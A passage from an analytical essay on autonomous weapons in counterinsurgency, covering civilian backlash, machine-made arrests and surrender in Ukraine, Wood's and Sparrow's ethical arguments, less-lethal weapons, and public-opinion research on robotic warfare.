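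Backlash applies to any machine that kills civilians, whether it patrols or strikes from the air, so reducing the number of deaths per attack could also reduce later violence. If a more careful weapon prevented 100 incidents like those in the Afghan study, it would also prevent about 600 violent incidents over the following weeks. That figure comes from a war in which foreigners did the killing. There is no evidence yet on whether people would resent a machine more than a soldier or blame the government that sent it equally for either.

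### What an army loses when its soldiers leave the villages

An insurgency survives largely because the army does not know who belongs to it. Villagers often know, but Lyall and Wilson argued in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) that armies have become worse at learning it from them. In their data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, states routinely won in the nineteenth century but much less often in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the change to motor vehicles. Soldiers who marched had to buy food from villagers and talk to them, whereas soldiers in armoured vehicles get their supplies from a base and have little contact with villagers. In the data, more mechanised armies were more likely to lose.

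They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division relied on armoured vehicles, while the 101st Airborne Division had far fewer and patrolled more on foot. The 101st gathered better information and used force more selectively.

There are good reasons to doubt that the vehicles were the cause. Nationalism and foreign support for rebels spread during the same century as motor vehicles, and statistical controls capture them only roughly. The study measures how mechanised a state's whole army was, but the force it sent to fight the insurgents may have been more or less mechanised than that. The two divisions in Iraq worked in different regions with different populations. In 2005 an American armoured cavalry regiment had one of the war's best-known successes, in the city of Tal Afar, after its soldiers moved into small outposts among the residents. This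 suggests that where soldiers live matters more than which vehicles they use.

Evidence from Vietnam is stronger because it comes closer to an experiment. An American computer program combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score and rounded it to one of five grades, which planners used when deciding where to bomb. Two hamlets with almost the same score could therefore get different grades, and the one with the worse grade got more bombs. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) used these differences to show that bombing strengthened the communist insurgents. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the probability that a village had a Vietcong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 38%.

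Dell and Querubin also compared villages on either side of a boundary between two military regions. On one side, the US Army relied on overwhelming firepower, while on the other, the Marines put small teams in villages to train local militias and provide security and aid. Insurgents attacked less on the Marines' side, and people there had a better opinion of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. The Marines both lived in the villages and dropped fewer bombs, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

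It also matters who the soldiers are. In a second study of Chechnya, *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010), Lyall found that insurgents carried out about 40% fewer attacks after sweeps by pro-Russian Chechens than after similar sweeps by Russians. The Chechens knew the families and could tell who was lying. Their local knowledge also made their threats against people who refused to cooperate more credible.

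Aggressive operations can stop people from giving soldiers information. Porter (2010), in *Doubling of SOF Night Raids Backfired in Kandahar*, reported that as special forces stepped up their raids, local people turned in a much smaller share of the roadside bombs. The fighting in Kandahar was also getting worse for other reasons, but villagers take a risk when they report a bomb to the government's soldiers, and they are less likely to take it soon after those soldiers have raided a relative's home.

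The findings about bombing apply most directly to machines that strike. A fleet of autonomous drones that flies in from a distant base resembles the American bombers in Vietnam, though it may well kill fewer bystanders. Residents would have no soldiers in the village to tell about a bomb under the road. The results for mechanised armies and for the Marines are more relevant to machines that patrol, but they are harder to apply because a machine's presence differs from a soldier's. A machine could stand at a crossroads all day and night, which soldiers rarely do, and software could translate what people say to it. But it couldn't share a meal with an elder, and people may not trust something that records every word.

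People can pass on some information without a soldier in the village. Shapiro and Weidmann found in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015) that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where mobile phone coverage expanded, plausibly because people could report insurgents without being seen. But informants also have to survive, and the Taliban often visited homes at night, when foreign soldiers had gone back to their bases. If patrol machines could protect a village through the night, people might tell the government more, but they would still need to believe that the government would arrest the man they named and not blow up the house next to theirs.

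## Can a machine make an arrest?

A force that wants insurgents alive, partly for what they know, has so far had to send soldiers to capture them. If machines could do this, a government could keep its soldiers out of danger and still make arrests. Remote-controlled robots have taken prisoners in Ukraine since July 2025, but those prisoners were uniformed soldiers who had decided to surrender, and people had to finish the arrests.

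### If a machine is so precise, why should it kill?

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood grants that autonomous weapons could do everything Arkin and other supporters hope, but he concludes that the weapons should not kill.

1. Suppose that machines aim and judge better than soldiers and can take risks that soldiers can't.
2. A force wins by putting enemy fighters out of action, and it can often do that without killing them.
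3. A machine this good could disable a fighter with a shot to the leg, or seize him.
4. Killing someone is wrong if disabling him would work equally well. A weapon built to kill in such cases also causes the "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" that Article 35 of the First Additional Protocol forbids.
5. If killing really is the only way, the machine can refer the decision to a human. It therefore never needs to kill on its own.

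Wood thinks the argument is even stronger in a counterinsurgency, because the target may be a civilian. Supporters of autonomous weapons can't easily rebut it by denying that the machines aim well and judge people accurately, since a machine that doesn't is less fit to kill on its own. Some supporters already accept part of the conclusion. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* argues that a narrow focus on killing distorts the mission of democratic armies, which can also provide security by deterring, capturing and wounding.

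The third step is the weakest. A bullet through the knee, which Wood suggests, can sever an artery, and a man with a shattered knee can still fire a rifle. If one in ten such wounds were fatal, a machine that shot the 99 wrongly flagged civilians in the earlier example would kill about 10 of them and cripple many of the rest. A machine that detains people who may be farmers is much easier to defend than one that wounds them.

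The legal part of the argument is also weaker than the moral part. Critics say that Article 35 covers only the choice of weapons. Wood answers that an autonomous weapon is a weapon, so the article covers what its designers program it to aim at. But the older treaties he relies on, such as the 1868 ban on exploding bullets, prohibit weapons that make death inevitable. A machine that fires ordinary bullets at a man's chest makes his death no more inevitable than a soldier firing them would. Wood concedes that his argument from necessity fails if killing brings a large enough military advantage, though he would require the state to prove that advantage before it deploys the weapon.

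He also argues that a state which treats insurgents as criminals must try to arrest them, as police do with the mafia. But in an armed conflict, a government may prosecute the insurgents it captures and still attack those at large.

The fifth step has a loophole, because Wood would let a human handler give blanket permission for whatever force the software selects. An officer could grant that permission at the start of every mission, and the machine could then kill again without a human approving each use of force. The safeguard works only if the human decides whether to use force against each particular person.

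Wood's later article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* defends some autonomous weapons that do kill. This is just about compatible with Wood's earlier position, because the later article compares these weapons with bombs, and a machine that could disarm everyone would be better than either.

### No life to defend

A soldier who shoots a man for reaching into his coat may plead self-defence, but a machine has no life to defend, and if its operator is far away, no one on its side is in danger. Arrest-on-sight allows lethal force when a suspect resists dangerously, but a man who fires at a robot in an empty field endangers only the robot. Likewise, a driver who fails to stop at a checkpoint where there are only machines endangers no one else, unless a bomb in the car could reach people nearby.

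By Melzer's three tests, a civilian who shoots at an army's robot to help the insurgents is taking a direct part in hostilities, because he is harming the army's military capacity. The law of war may therefore allow the army to attack him even though no one is in danger. Self-defence matters where permission to shoot depends on a threat to life, as it does under law-enforcement rules, under arrest-on-sight and in many armies' instructions for dealing with people they haven't identified. A government that uses machines under such rules has to give up self-defence, the justification its soldiers have used most often.

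A robot can still defend other people. It may be the only thing protecting a village, or bullets fired at it may be hitting the houses behind it. These are good reasons to use force, but someone has to be able to say who is in danger.

### Prisoners taken with robots in Ukraine

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its machines. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, the brigade attacked a fortified position with small flying drones and with ground robots carrying anti-tank mines. As a robot approached the wrecked dugout, the Russians inside wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender, and the Ukrainians saw the message through a drone's camera. Flying drones then guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers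 took them into custody. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry entered the position only after the surrender.

A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives a different account, in which a robot broadcast an order to surrender or die and 17 Russians came out with their hands up. Two prisoners seems more likely, because Charter 97's *For The First Time In The History Of Wars, The AFU Robots* (2025) reports that the Ukrainian military gave that number to The Washington Post.

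In January 2026, the manufacturer DevDroid released a video of three Russian soldiers surrendering to a ground robot armed with a machine gun. They walked up one by one, took off their gear and lay down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) calls the robot autonomous, while Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes it as remotely piloted. The disagreement is probably over what "autonomous" means, since the robot's software can detect and track targets but it works under remote supervision, according to UNITED24 Media's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*.

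Soldiers have also surrendered to flying drones, and there is a lot of footage of it (404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*). Russia reports similar cases. Its state news agency said that in June 2026 a Russian drone led a Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions to surrender (RIA Novosti's *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026)). The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that more than 100 Russians surrendered that winter thanks to uncrewed systems.

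The largest case became public in October 2026, when Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians in an operation that used robots dropped behind enemy lines and armoured carriers packed with explosives (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). People controlled the robots remotely (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026, *Ukraine-Krieg*). But a Ukrainian commander said the Russians had been encircled without adequate supplies (NV, 2026, *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water*), so many of them might have surrendered to anyone.

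Nearly all of this evidence comes from one of the armies or from companies that sell the robots, and they have little reason to publish failures. Nobody has counted the soldiers who ignored a machine's order or died trying to obey it. Still, the videos and the number of separate cases make it hard to doubt that people will surrender to machines. Charter 97's *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own* (2026) reports that one Ukrainian manufacturer admitted it had not expected this.

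Insurgents would be harder to arrest this way than the Russian soldiers who surrendered to Ukrainian robots. The Russians wore uniforms and held known positions, so nobody had to work out who they were. They also chose to surrender, usually to a machine that could kill them, and an unarmed robot might not have persuaded them. Ukrainian troops wanted them alive to exchange for Ukrainian prisoners, so a Russian who gave up could hope to go home. An insurgent who expects torture or a death sentence has much less reason to surrender.

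### Finding and warning the suspect

An arrest begins with identification, and people still have to establish why someone's face is on a list of suspects. Machines can already give the warning that comes next. In July 2026, a Ukrainian drone with a loudspeaker helped persuade three Russians near Pokrovsk to surrender, and they followed it to Ukrainian positions. The operation took two days, according to Channel 24's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026). *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* cites reports that South Korean sentry guns have long been able to shout a warning, demand surrender and recognise several signs of it.

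A villager who hears such an order has to believe that obeying is safer than running. If the same army's drones have been killing his neighbours, he may well run, which may make him look guilty. An army could reduce this problem by using clearly marked, unarmed machines for arrests and having a person answer questions through the loudspeaker in the local language.

### Recognising surrender

Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Failing to notice the surrender does not automatically excuse an attacker, because the article also protects people the attacker should have recognised as out of the fight. Article 40 forbids fighting under a policy of leaving no survivors. Customary law also protects people who surrender in civil wars.

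In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) examined what follows if a machine can't recognise surrender. He thought recognising what a person is doing would be much harder for a machine than recognising that the person is a soldier. Signs of surrender vary between armies and situations, and the intention behind them may be genuine or feigned.

Sparrow argues that the risk of killing people who have surrendered matters more the longer a weapon operates without anyone checking its target. A torpedo may travel for 40 minutes, and the ship might raise a white flag in that time. Sinking the ship would then be a tragedy but not a crime, because the person who fired had made sure that it was still fighting. Sparrow calls this a tight leash. A weapon on a long leash searches a wide area and attacks targets that no human has checked for signs of surrender. He argues that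 using such a weapon may come close to ordering that no one be spared. A machine that searched a district for insurgents to kill on sight would be on a very long leash.

Sparrow leaves open whether the machine would have to be as reliable as real soldiers are, as reliable as conscientious soldiers would be, or almost perfect. He also considers giving fighters electronic beacons to signal surrender, but finds it "wildly implausible" that insurgents would have them. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) concludes that using autonomous weapons against insurgents in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

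Wood replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law requires a person who wants to surrender to show it clearly, so attackers don't have to guess his intentions, and that machines can reliably recognise someone who lays down his weapon and raises his hands. This is a good answer for the standard gestures, but a less convincing one for the Russians in the Kharkiv region, who surrendered with a piece of cardboard. Software can now read handwriting in a photograph, so Sparrow's doubts about machine vision are somewhat less convincing than they were in 2015. But a cheap drone programmed to look for raised hands would have missed the cardboard, whereas the people watching the video understood it at once.

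An insurgent, or a shepherd mistaken for one, may also not know that anyone is about to attack him, and he may have no weapon to put down. Sparrow notes that attackers are not usually thought to owe their enemies an explicit chance to surrender. Under a kill-on-sight rule, the shepherd could therefore die without having had a reason to raise his hands. A machine following an arrest-on-sight rule warns him first, and if it is unarmed, it can't kill him when it misreads a gesture.

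### Restraining, searching and handing over

No robot handcuffed anyone in the Ukrainian accounts. The prisoners in the DevDroid video cooperated by lying down. A robot of that kind could not arrest even an unarmed suspect who sat down and refused to move. Wood imagines robots that walk into insurgent camps and drag people to the nearest police station, but he thinks they are probably decades away. He also quotes the engineer John Canning, whose "dream machine" would take an enemy's rifle, saw it in half and hand him back the pieces. Sparrow doubts that this would be practical. Even if it worked, the insurgent would remain free and could find another rifle.

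A machine can do part of a search by telling the suspect to take off his coat and turn around in front of a camera. People still have to check him for a hidden grenade before they put him in a vehicle with others.

Guarding a prisoner is harder than guarding a place. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian ground robot, with a remote operator and drones overhead, defended an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025. But a prisoner needs water, and may need a tourniquet or protection from his neighbours. He may also try to escape. That would end his protection under Article 41, but under arrest-on-sight the machine could not shoot him just for walking away, so it would have to follow him.

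Flying drones can lead a willing prisoner, and ground robots could carry a wounded one. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, including evacuations (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*). But someone has to take custody of the prisoner when he arrives. In another capture, near Huliaipole, soldiers waiting behind the robot covered the Russians with their weapons and led them away (Euromaidan Press, *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot*, 2026).

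Today's machines are therefore most useful early in an arrest, when someone has to approach an armed man and find out what he will do. People are still needed later, but by then he has usually put down his weapon, and they can choose where to meet him. Even if robots can never handcuff anyone, this division of labour could remove much of the danger to soldiers.

### How insurgents would respond

Insurgents would soon learn that the machines hold their fire. They could stop shooting when one arrived and start again when it left. Sparrow points out that this would not be treachery. They could also pretend to surrender and then attack, which the law of war forbids as perfidy.

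Insurgents gain less by faking surrender to a robot than to soldiers. The trick kills soldiers because they leave cover to collect the prisoner, whereas a robot would only be wrecked, and its camera may have recorded who did it. The robot that held the intersection belongs to a class that costs between $10,000 and $30,000. Losing 100 of them would cost at most $3 million, about as much as 26 Hellfire missiles at the price Wood gives. A rich army could afford that, but a poor one might not. Insurgents could also steal the guns from captured robots, which is another reason to send unarmed ones first. A false surrender could still kill the soldiers who come to take custody of the suspect, so they should stay away until he has shown the camera that he is unarmed.

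The possibility that a suspect is wearing a bomb is one of a soldier's strongest reasons to shoot early. A robot can let the suspect come close and open his coat, as long as nobody else is within range of the blast. In a crowded market, an order to stop might make him set off the bomb, so a shot could be justified to protect the crowd. But the British soldiers in Gibraltar mistakenly believed there was a bomb, so a person should decide whether to shoot.

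The most practical objection is that a flying drone cannot detain anybody. It can only watch a suspect until police or soldiers arrive. That may take ten minutes in a town the government holds but a day in a remote valley, and by then the suspect may have reached a cave or a crowd. Sparrow adds that if nobody comes to collect people who have surrendered to a machine, they may legitimately take up arms again after a reasonable time. Commanders would then start to suspect that every surrender to a machine was a trick.

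Schmitt's idea of effective capture might protect a suspect surrounded by drones, but Wood argues in the later article that nobody is defenceless until he is detained or incapacitated. On Wood's view, an insurgent who has not surrendered would remain a lawful target until the police arrived. A government that wanted the arrest to succeed would have to rule out drone attacks on him until then.

### Weapons that are not supposed to kill

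A machine that meets resistance might use rubber bullets, gas or an electric shock. Sparrow prefers to call such weapons "sub-lethal", because almost all of them kill some people. A rubber bullet can hit someone in the temple, gas can suffocate a person with asthma, and microwave weapons can burn people who cannot get away. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. About 130 hostages died, most from the gas. Gas also raises a legal problem, because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but prohibits it as a method of warfare.

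Less-lethal weapons can also tempt a force to shoot on weaker evidence. Let *d* be the harm that the weapon does to the person it hits, as a share of the harm of killing him. With no soldier at risk, and ignoring the insurgent's own suffering, the earlier formula becomes

*p* > *d* × *C* / (*d* × *C* + *M*)

If a weapon stopped him as surely as killing him would, but did a tenth of the harm, the threshold for shooting him would fall from 80% to 29%, using the same invented weights as before. The force could then regularly shoot people who were probably civilians and believe it was acting reasonably.

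The remedy is to use these weapons only against someone who violently resists arrest or threatens others, never as a substitute for finding out who he is. Bystanders would still sometimes get hurt, but a stray rubber bullet will usually do much less harm than a missile.

### When arrests become cheap

If arrests no longer risk soldiers' lives, a government may make far more of them. This is the moral hazard argument again, applied to detentions instead of deaths. Suppose, as before, that a wrongful detention is a fiftieth as bad as a wrongful death. A policy that spared 10 civilians' lives but detained 500 more innocent people would then do as much harm as it prevented.

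Wood considers the worry that an oppressive regime would use robots to round up dissidents, hold rigged trials and execute them. He replies that the fault would lie with the regime, which could also use its forces to kill its opponents directly. He even thinks arrests would be preferable to direct killing, because outside organisations can observe a trial more easily than a battle.

This reply works for a regime that would otherwise have killed the same people, but not for one that would have left most of them alone because mass killing would have caused an outcry or because its soldiers would have refused to make so many arrests. Machines that detain people could make repression easier even if they never shoot anyone.

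The need for people to handle each detainee after an arrest can limit how many arrests machines make, but only if the law gives every detainee a prompt hearing and releases those who don't get one. Otherwise, if machines bring in 200 men in one night and the local judges can hear 10 cases a day, a shepherd arrested by mistake could wait up to 20 days for a hearing.

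## Does public opinion restrain the use of autonomous weapons against insurgents?

Prompt hearings and decent prisons cost money, and a government that can kill insurgents from a distance is more likely to pay for them if its voters object to the killing. People who live where the weapons operate might also restrain the government, if they stop helping its forces or press their own leaders to keep the weapons out. Foreign audiences, including voters in allied countries, can make a campaign diplomatically damaging. Researchers have mostly surveyed voters, especially Americans, and have rarely surveyed people who live where the weapons would be used.

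### What voters say about machines that kill

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey, in which 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan, rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI in January 2026. The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. The question described a defensive system on a battlefield, and people would presumably give a lower rating to a drone that searches villages for insurgents.

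American polls from the same year found stronger resistance. In a Fox News poll taken about a month into the war with Iran, nearly two thirds of voters were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, in which only 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted the country to research them but not deploy them. The Pentagon was then in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for fully autonomous weapons, and the news may have made people warier than usual.

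In the Fox News poll's most lopsided result, 93% of voters wanted a human to make the final decision on any strike that could kill people. But by one Israeli officer's account, a human approved Lavender's targets too, after about 20 seconds each. Most voters probably imagine a more thorough review, but the question did not specify how long the human should take or what he should check. Public pressure could therefore produce a rule that requires an officer's approval but does little to protect misidentified civilians.

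Opinion also depends on whether other countries are developing the weapons. Gallup found in 2025 that 48% of Americans opposed developing them and 39% supported it, but Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinion changed when the question supposed that another country was working on them. Fear of insurgents is unlikely to lead American voters to support an arms race, but fear of China may well do so. Weapons bought to deter China would then be available for use against insurgents, even though voters had not been asked about that use.

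Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes go with support. For the fully autonomous system, a belief that AI benefits society predicted support about four times as strongly as moral objections to lethal autonomy predicted opposition. A single survey can't show that this relationship is causal, but if it is, people who come to like AI at work and at home may also become more relaxed about autonomous weapons.

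### Would a more accurate machine win them over?

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, reports an experiment that gave 999 Americans in June 2022 almost exactly the choice a counterinsurgency commander might face. Respondents read about a UN-mandated operation against the Islamist insurgents of Boko Haram in Nigeria, in which intelligence suggested that a village contained a training camp. The commander could attack the camp with a remotely operated drone or an autonomous one, and respondents said which they preferred. The researchers randomly varied what people read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

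| What respondents read about the risk of misidentification | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The risk is the same for both drones | about 13% |
| The risk is somewhat higher for the remotely operated drone | about 61% |
| The risk is much higher for the remotely operated drone | about 66% |

The last three percentages are calculated from the odds ratios the researchers report. For example, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone rose about tenfold between the second and third rows.

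The initial aversion came partly from a belief that autonomous drones were less accurate. In a separate survey, 300 people read the version without risk figures and guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentifying its target, compared with 37% for the human-piloted drone. But even people who thought the two risks were about equal tended to prefer the human pilot, and roughly a third of respondents still did when the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no measurable difference.

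Both drones kept the UN troops out of danger, so the experiment separates autonomy from the safety of soldiers better than most polls do. Its weakness is that respondents had to accept the risk figures as given, whereas real voters would hear them from the army or the manufacturer and could seldom check them. If a claim of slightly better accuracy can raise support from 13% to 61%, a government has a strong reason to make that claim even without good evidence. The experiment also did not offer arrest as an option.

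The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran a similar experiment, published as *Mind over Metal*, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of misidentification and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. This suggests that calling the targets terrorists would not make voters more tolerant of autonomous weapons.

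Researchers disagree about what such shifts mean. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) distinguish people who object to something inherent in autonomous weapons from people who worry about the weapons' results. Better machines might persuade the second group, but someone who thinks it degrading for software to choose whom to kill has no reason to change their mind when the error rate falls.

### Soldiers' deaths and long wars

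Casualty aversion is the tendency of support for a war to fall as a country's own soldiers die in it. The political scientist John Mueller gave the classic estimate in *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973). During the wars in Korea and Vietnam, American support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties grew tenfold:

change in support ≈ −15 × log₁₀(new casualties / old casualties)

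By this formula, halving casualties by using machines for some patrols would raise support by only 4 or 5 points, while preventing 99% of them would raise it by 30. A government would therefore gain far more politically from replacing nearly all its soldiers than from replacing a few. The formula is rough because casualties and time increased together in both wars, and some people may have withdrawn their support because the fighting had gone on so long.

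Casualties are especially likely to erode public support for long counterinsurgencies, because deaths accumulate over years and voters have trouble seeing what the soldiers died for. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), the political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke point out that insurgents fight few decisive battles. Even a battle they lose can look like proof of their strength, as the Tet Offensive did in Vietnam. American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan declined as casualties rose.

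#### Experiments with drones and ground troops

If casualty aversion is strong, people should support an attack more readily when no soldier takes part. Polls about Islamic State in 2014 seem to fit this, though events can matter more than the choice of weapon. In a poll published in June, 56% of Americans favoured drone strikes and 43% favoured strikes by crewed aircraft. Islamic State then beheaded an American journalist on video. In September, 71% favoured air strikes in Iraq, but only 39% favoured sending ground troops. Support for strikes by aircraft was therefore 28 points higher in September than in June, though the questions were not identical, while the gap between drones and crewed aircraft in June was 13 points.

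Walsh and Schulzke tested the effect of the weapon by giving Americans mock news stories about a planned attack that differed only in whether a drone, a crewed aircraft or ground troops would carry it out. In an experiment with a nationally representative sample, both Democrats and Republicans supported drone strikes more than ground troops, but support for drone strikes was about the same as for strikes by crewed aircraft. In another experiment, drones received more support than either alternative. The effect was moderate, about as large as that of a good chance of success or a low risk to civilians. Using drones also didn't make people more willing to back missions that were likely to fail, which counts against the strongest version of the moral hazard argument.

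Even this moderate effect may be an overestimate, because people who read that commanders chose a drone may infer other things about the mission, such as that the place is too dangerous for troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the design in three experiments but told respondents that drones or ground troops were chosen because of the weather. Support was then the same for both.

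This is good evidence that voters don't approve an attack merely because it is safe for their own side, but weaker evidence about a long war. The respondents judged a single planned attack in which nobody had yet died, whereas opposition to casualties grows with real deaths over several years. Autonomous weapons might do little to make a war popular at the start but still keep it from becoming unpopular later, which a ten-minute survey can't test.

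#### Protecting troops with autonomous weapons

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, examined whether protecting troops would make autonomous weapons more acceptable. When he gave no context, 48% of his convenience sample of Americans opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Support was higher among people who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz concludes that opposition depends on context and that it is too early to say the weapons offend the public conscience, a standard that campaigners for a ban take from the law of war.

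Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey Horowitz had built on, objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that his experiment tested only reasons to support the weapons. None of his groups read about civilian deaths or malfunctions. Horowitz replied that people already opposed the weapons, so it was more informative to test whether anything could reduce their opposition. Both points are fair. The experiment shows how a government could win support for the weapons, but not how voters would react after also hearing opponents' arguments.

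In answers to open-ended questions in Carpenter's survey, most supporters of autonomous weapons said they wanted to protect their own forces, and very few mentioned foreign civilians. Yet soldiers and veterans, whose lives the weapons are supposed to save, opposed them even more than other Americans did, according to Good Authority.

#### Foreign civilians and one's own soldiers

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans would accept the deaths of foreign civilians to spare American soldiers. In their experiment, published in 2017, Americans read about a war with Iran that the United States could win by an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or end by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Close to 60% said they would approve of the bombing, even when it was expected to kill two million civilians.

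No counterinsurgency involves a choice on that scale, but the result suggests that we shouldn't assume voters will protect foreign civilians when doing so endangers their own soldiers. Autonomous weapons remove that trade-off by fighting in the soldiers' place. Walsh and Schulzke found that support for an attack falls when it endangers civilians unnecessarily, and falls further when people learn that it violates international law, even if the targeted group directly threatens the United States. Voters may therefore be stricter about civilian deaths in a war fought by machines, because they can no longer excuse those deaths as necessary to bring soldiers home.

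### Would voters demand arrest?

No published survey seems to have asked voters whether a machine should kill or arrest an identified insurgent. The closest evidence comes from polls about the American attacks on alleged drug boats, and their results varied widely depending on how the questions were worded.

- In November 2025, 29% of Americans supported using the military to kill suspected traffickers without a judge or court being involved, according to Reuters' *Just 29% of Americans support US military killing drug suspects* (2025).
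- In December, 34% supported strikes without prior authorisation from a judge or court and 48% opposed them, according to Reuters (2025).
- In the same month, YouGov (2025) asked about attacks on boats containing suspected smugglers, and 48% approved while 41% disapproved.
- In another survey, 62% supported military action against suspected traffickers, according to Task & Purpose.

Support was much lower in the two polls that mentioned a court. Evidently, many people don't think about legal process until they are reminded of it, but then they care about it. That is encouraging for supporters of arrest, although requiring a judge's permission to kill someone is different from requiring soldiers to capture him. None of these questions offered capture as an alternative.

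Voters objected more clearly to killing people who could no longer fight. YouGov found that 59% thought killing the survivors of a boat attack would be unjustified, and 22% thought it would be justified. Similarly, lawyers debating whether to kill or capture insurgents broadly agree that the helpless should not be killed, but disagree about almost everyone else.

The polls did not stop the strikes. The campaign had killed 87 people when Reuters published its December poll, and the death toll almost tripled over the next year. When the public is divided, opposition restrains a government only if the government needs the opponents' votes. Republicans approved of the attacks by 86% to 7% in the YouGov poll, so a Republican president had little to fear from his own party.

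Arresting insurgents has so far usually meant risking soldiers, which gives voters who are averse to losing soldiers a reason to prefer missile strikes. If robots could approach suspects first, that reason would largely disappear. It is unclear whether voters would then prefer arrests or object to paying to imprison large numbers of foreign suspects.

### The people who live under the weapons

The nine-country survey left out countries with active war zones, and participants in the experiments described above would watch the war from a distance. Researchers would have to survey villagers in Somalia or northern Nigeria to learn whether they would fear an autonomous drone more than a soldier, or prefer it to a frightened patrol.

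Local opinion can influence a foreign army even though local people cannot vote in its country. Angry villagers may help the insurgents or stop reporting bombs. They can also exert influence through their own government. Walsh and Schulzke attribute the stricter procedures the United States introduced in early 2012 for drone strikes in Pakistan partly to growing criticism from Pakistani parties over civilian deaths. Strikes there had already fallen sharply in 2011, so the new procedures can explain only part of the decline.

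Pakistan also shows how leaders can evade public opinion at home. In 2004 its government authorised an American drone strike in South Waziristan and at first claimed to have carried it out itself, yet it also criticised American actions in public. Voters there could hardly punish anyone for the policy when they didn't know who was responsible for it.

Autonomous weapons could weaken this influence further. Soldiers need bases, supply roads and interpreters, and the host country can demand something in return for them. Walsh and Schulzke note that drones already reduce the need for large forward bases and for allies who may ask for concessions. If autonomous weapons could be launched from a ship and find their own targets, a foreign government would need even less from the local population.

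Allied publics could lose some influence in the same way. American drones over Yemen and Somalia have relied on a satellite relay station at Ramstein, in Germany, which has given German opponents of the strikes a specific place to protest. A drone that did not need a constant link to a pilot would depend less on such a station.

### Will voters still pay attention?

An optimistic view is that people will be less forgiving of civilian deaths when machines cause them. Walsh and Schulzke led some respondents to expect few civilian deaths from a strike and others to expect more, then described the same outcome to both groups. Those who had expected fewer deaths expressed more regret and were less satisfied. The effect was weaker when a crewed aircraft carried out the precision strike. A government that advertises its machines as precise may therefore face more anger when they kill civilians.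 Psychologists have also found that people forgive human errors more readily than errors by machines.

Publicised civilian deaths have sometimes led to tighter rules. McChrystal's restrictions in Afghanistan came soon after the Farah strikes, but he was worried about losing Afghans' support. His decision is therefore better evidence that the local population influences commanders than that American voters do.

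A more pessimistic view is that voters will stop paying attention to wars fought with autonomous weapons. In 1995 an American pilot, Scott O'Grady, was shot down over Bosnia and evaded capture for six days, and his rescue was a major news story. When the United States lost a Predator drone there that August, far fewer people noticed. Local reporters can cover a soldier's funeral and interview the family, but they have no similar story when a machine is lost, and the civilians it killed died far away.

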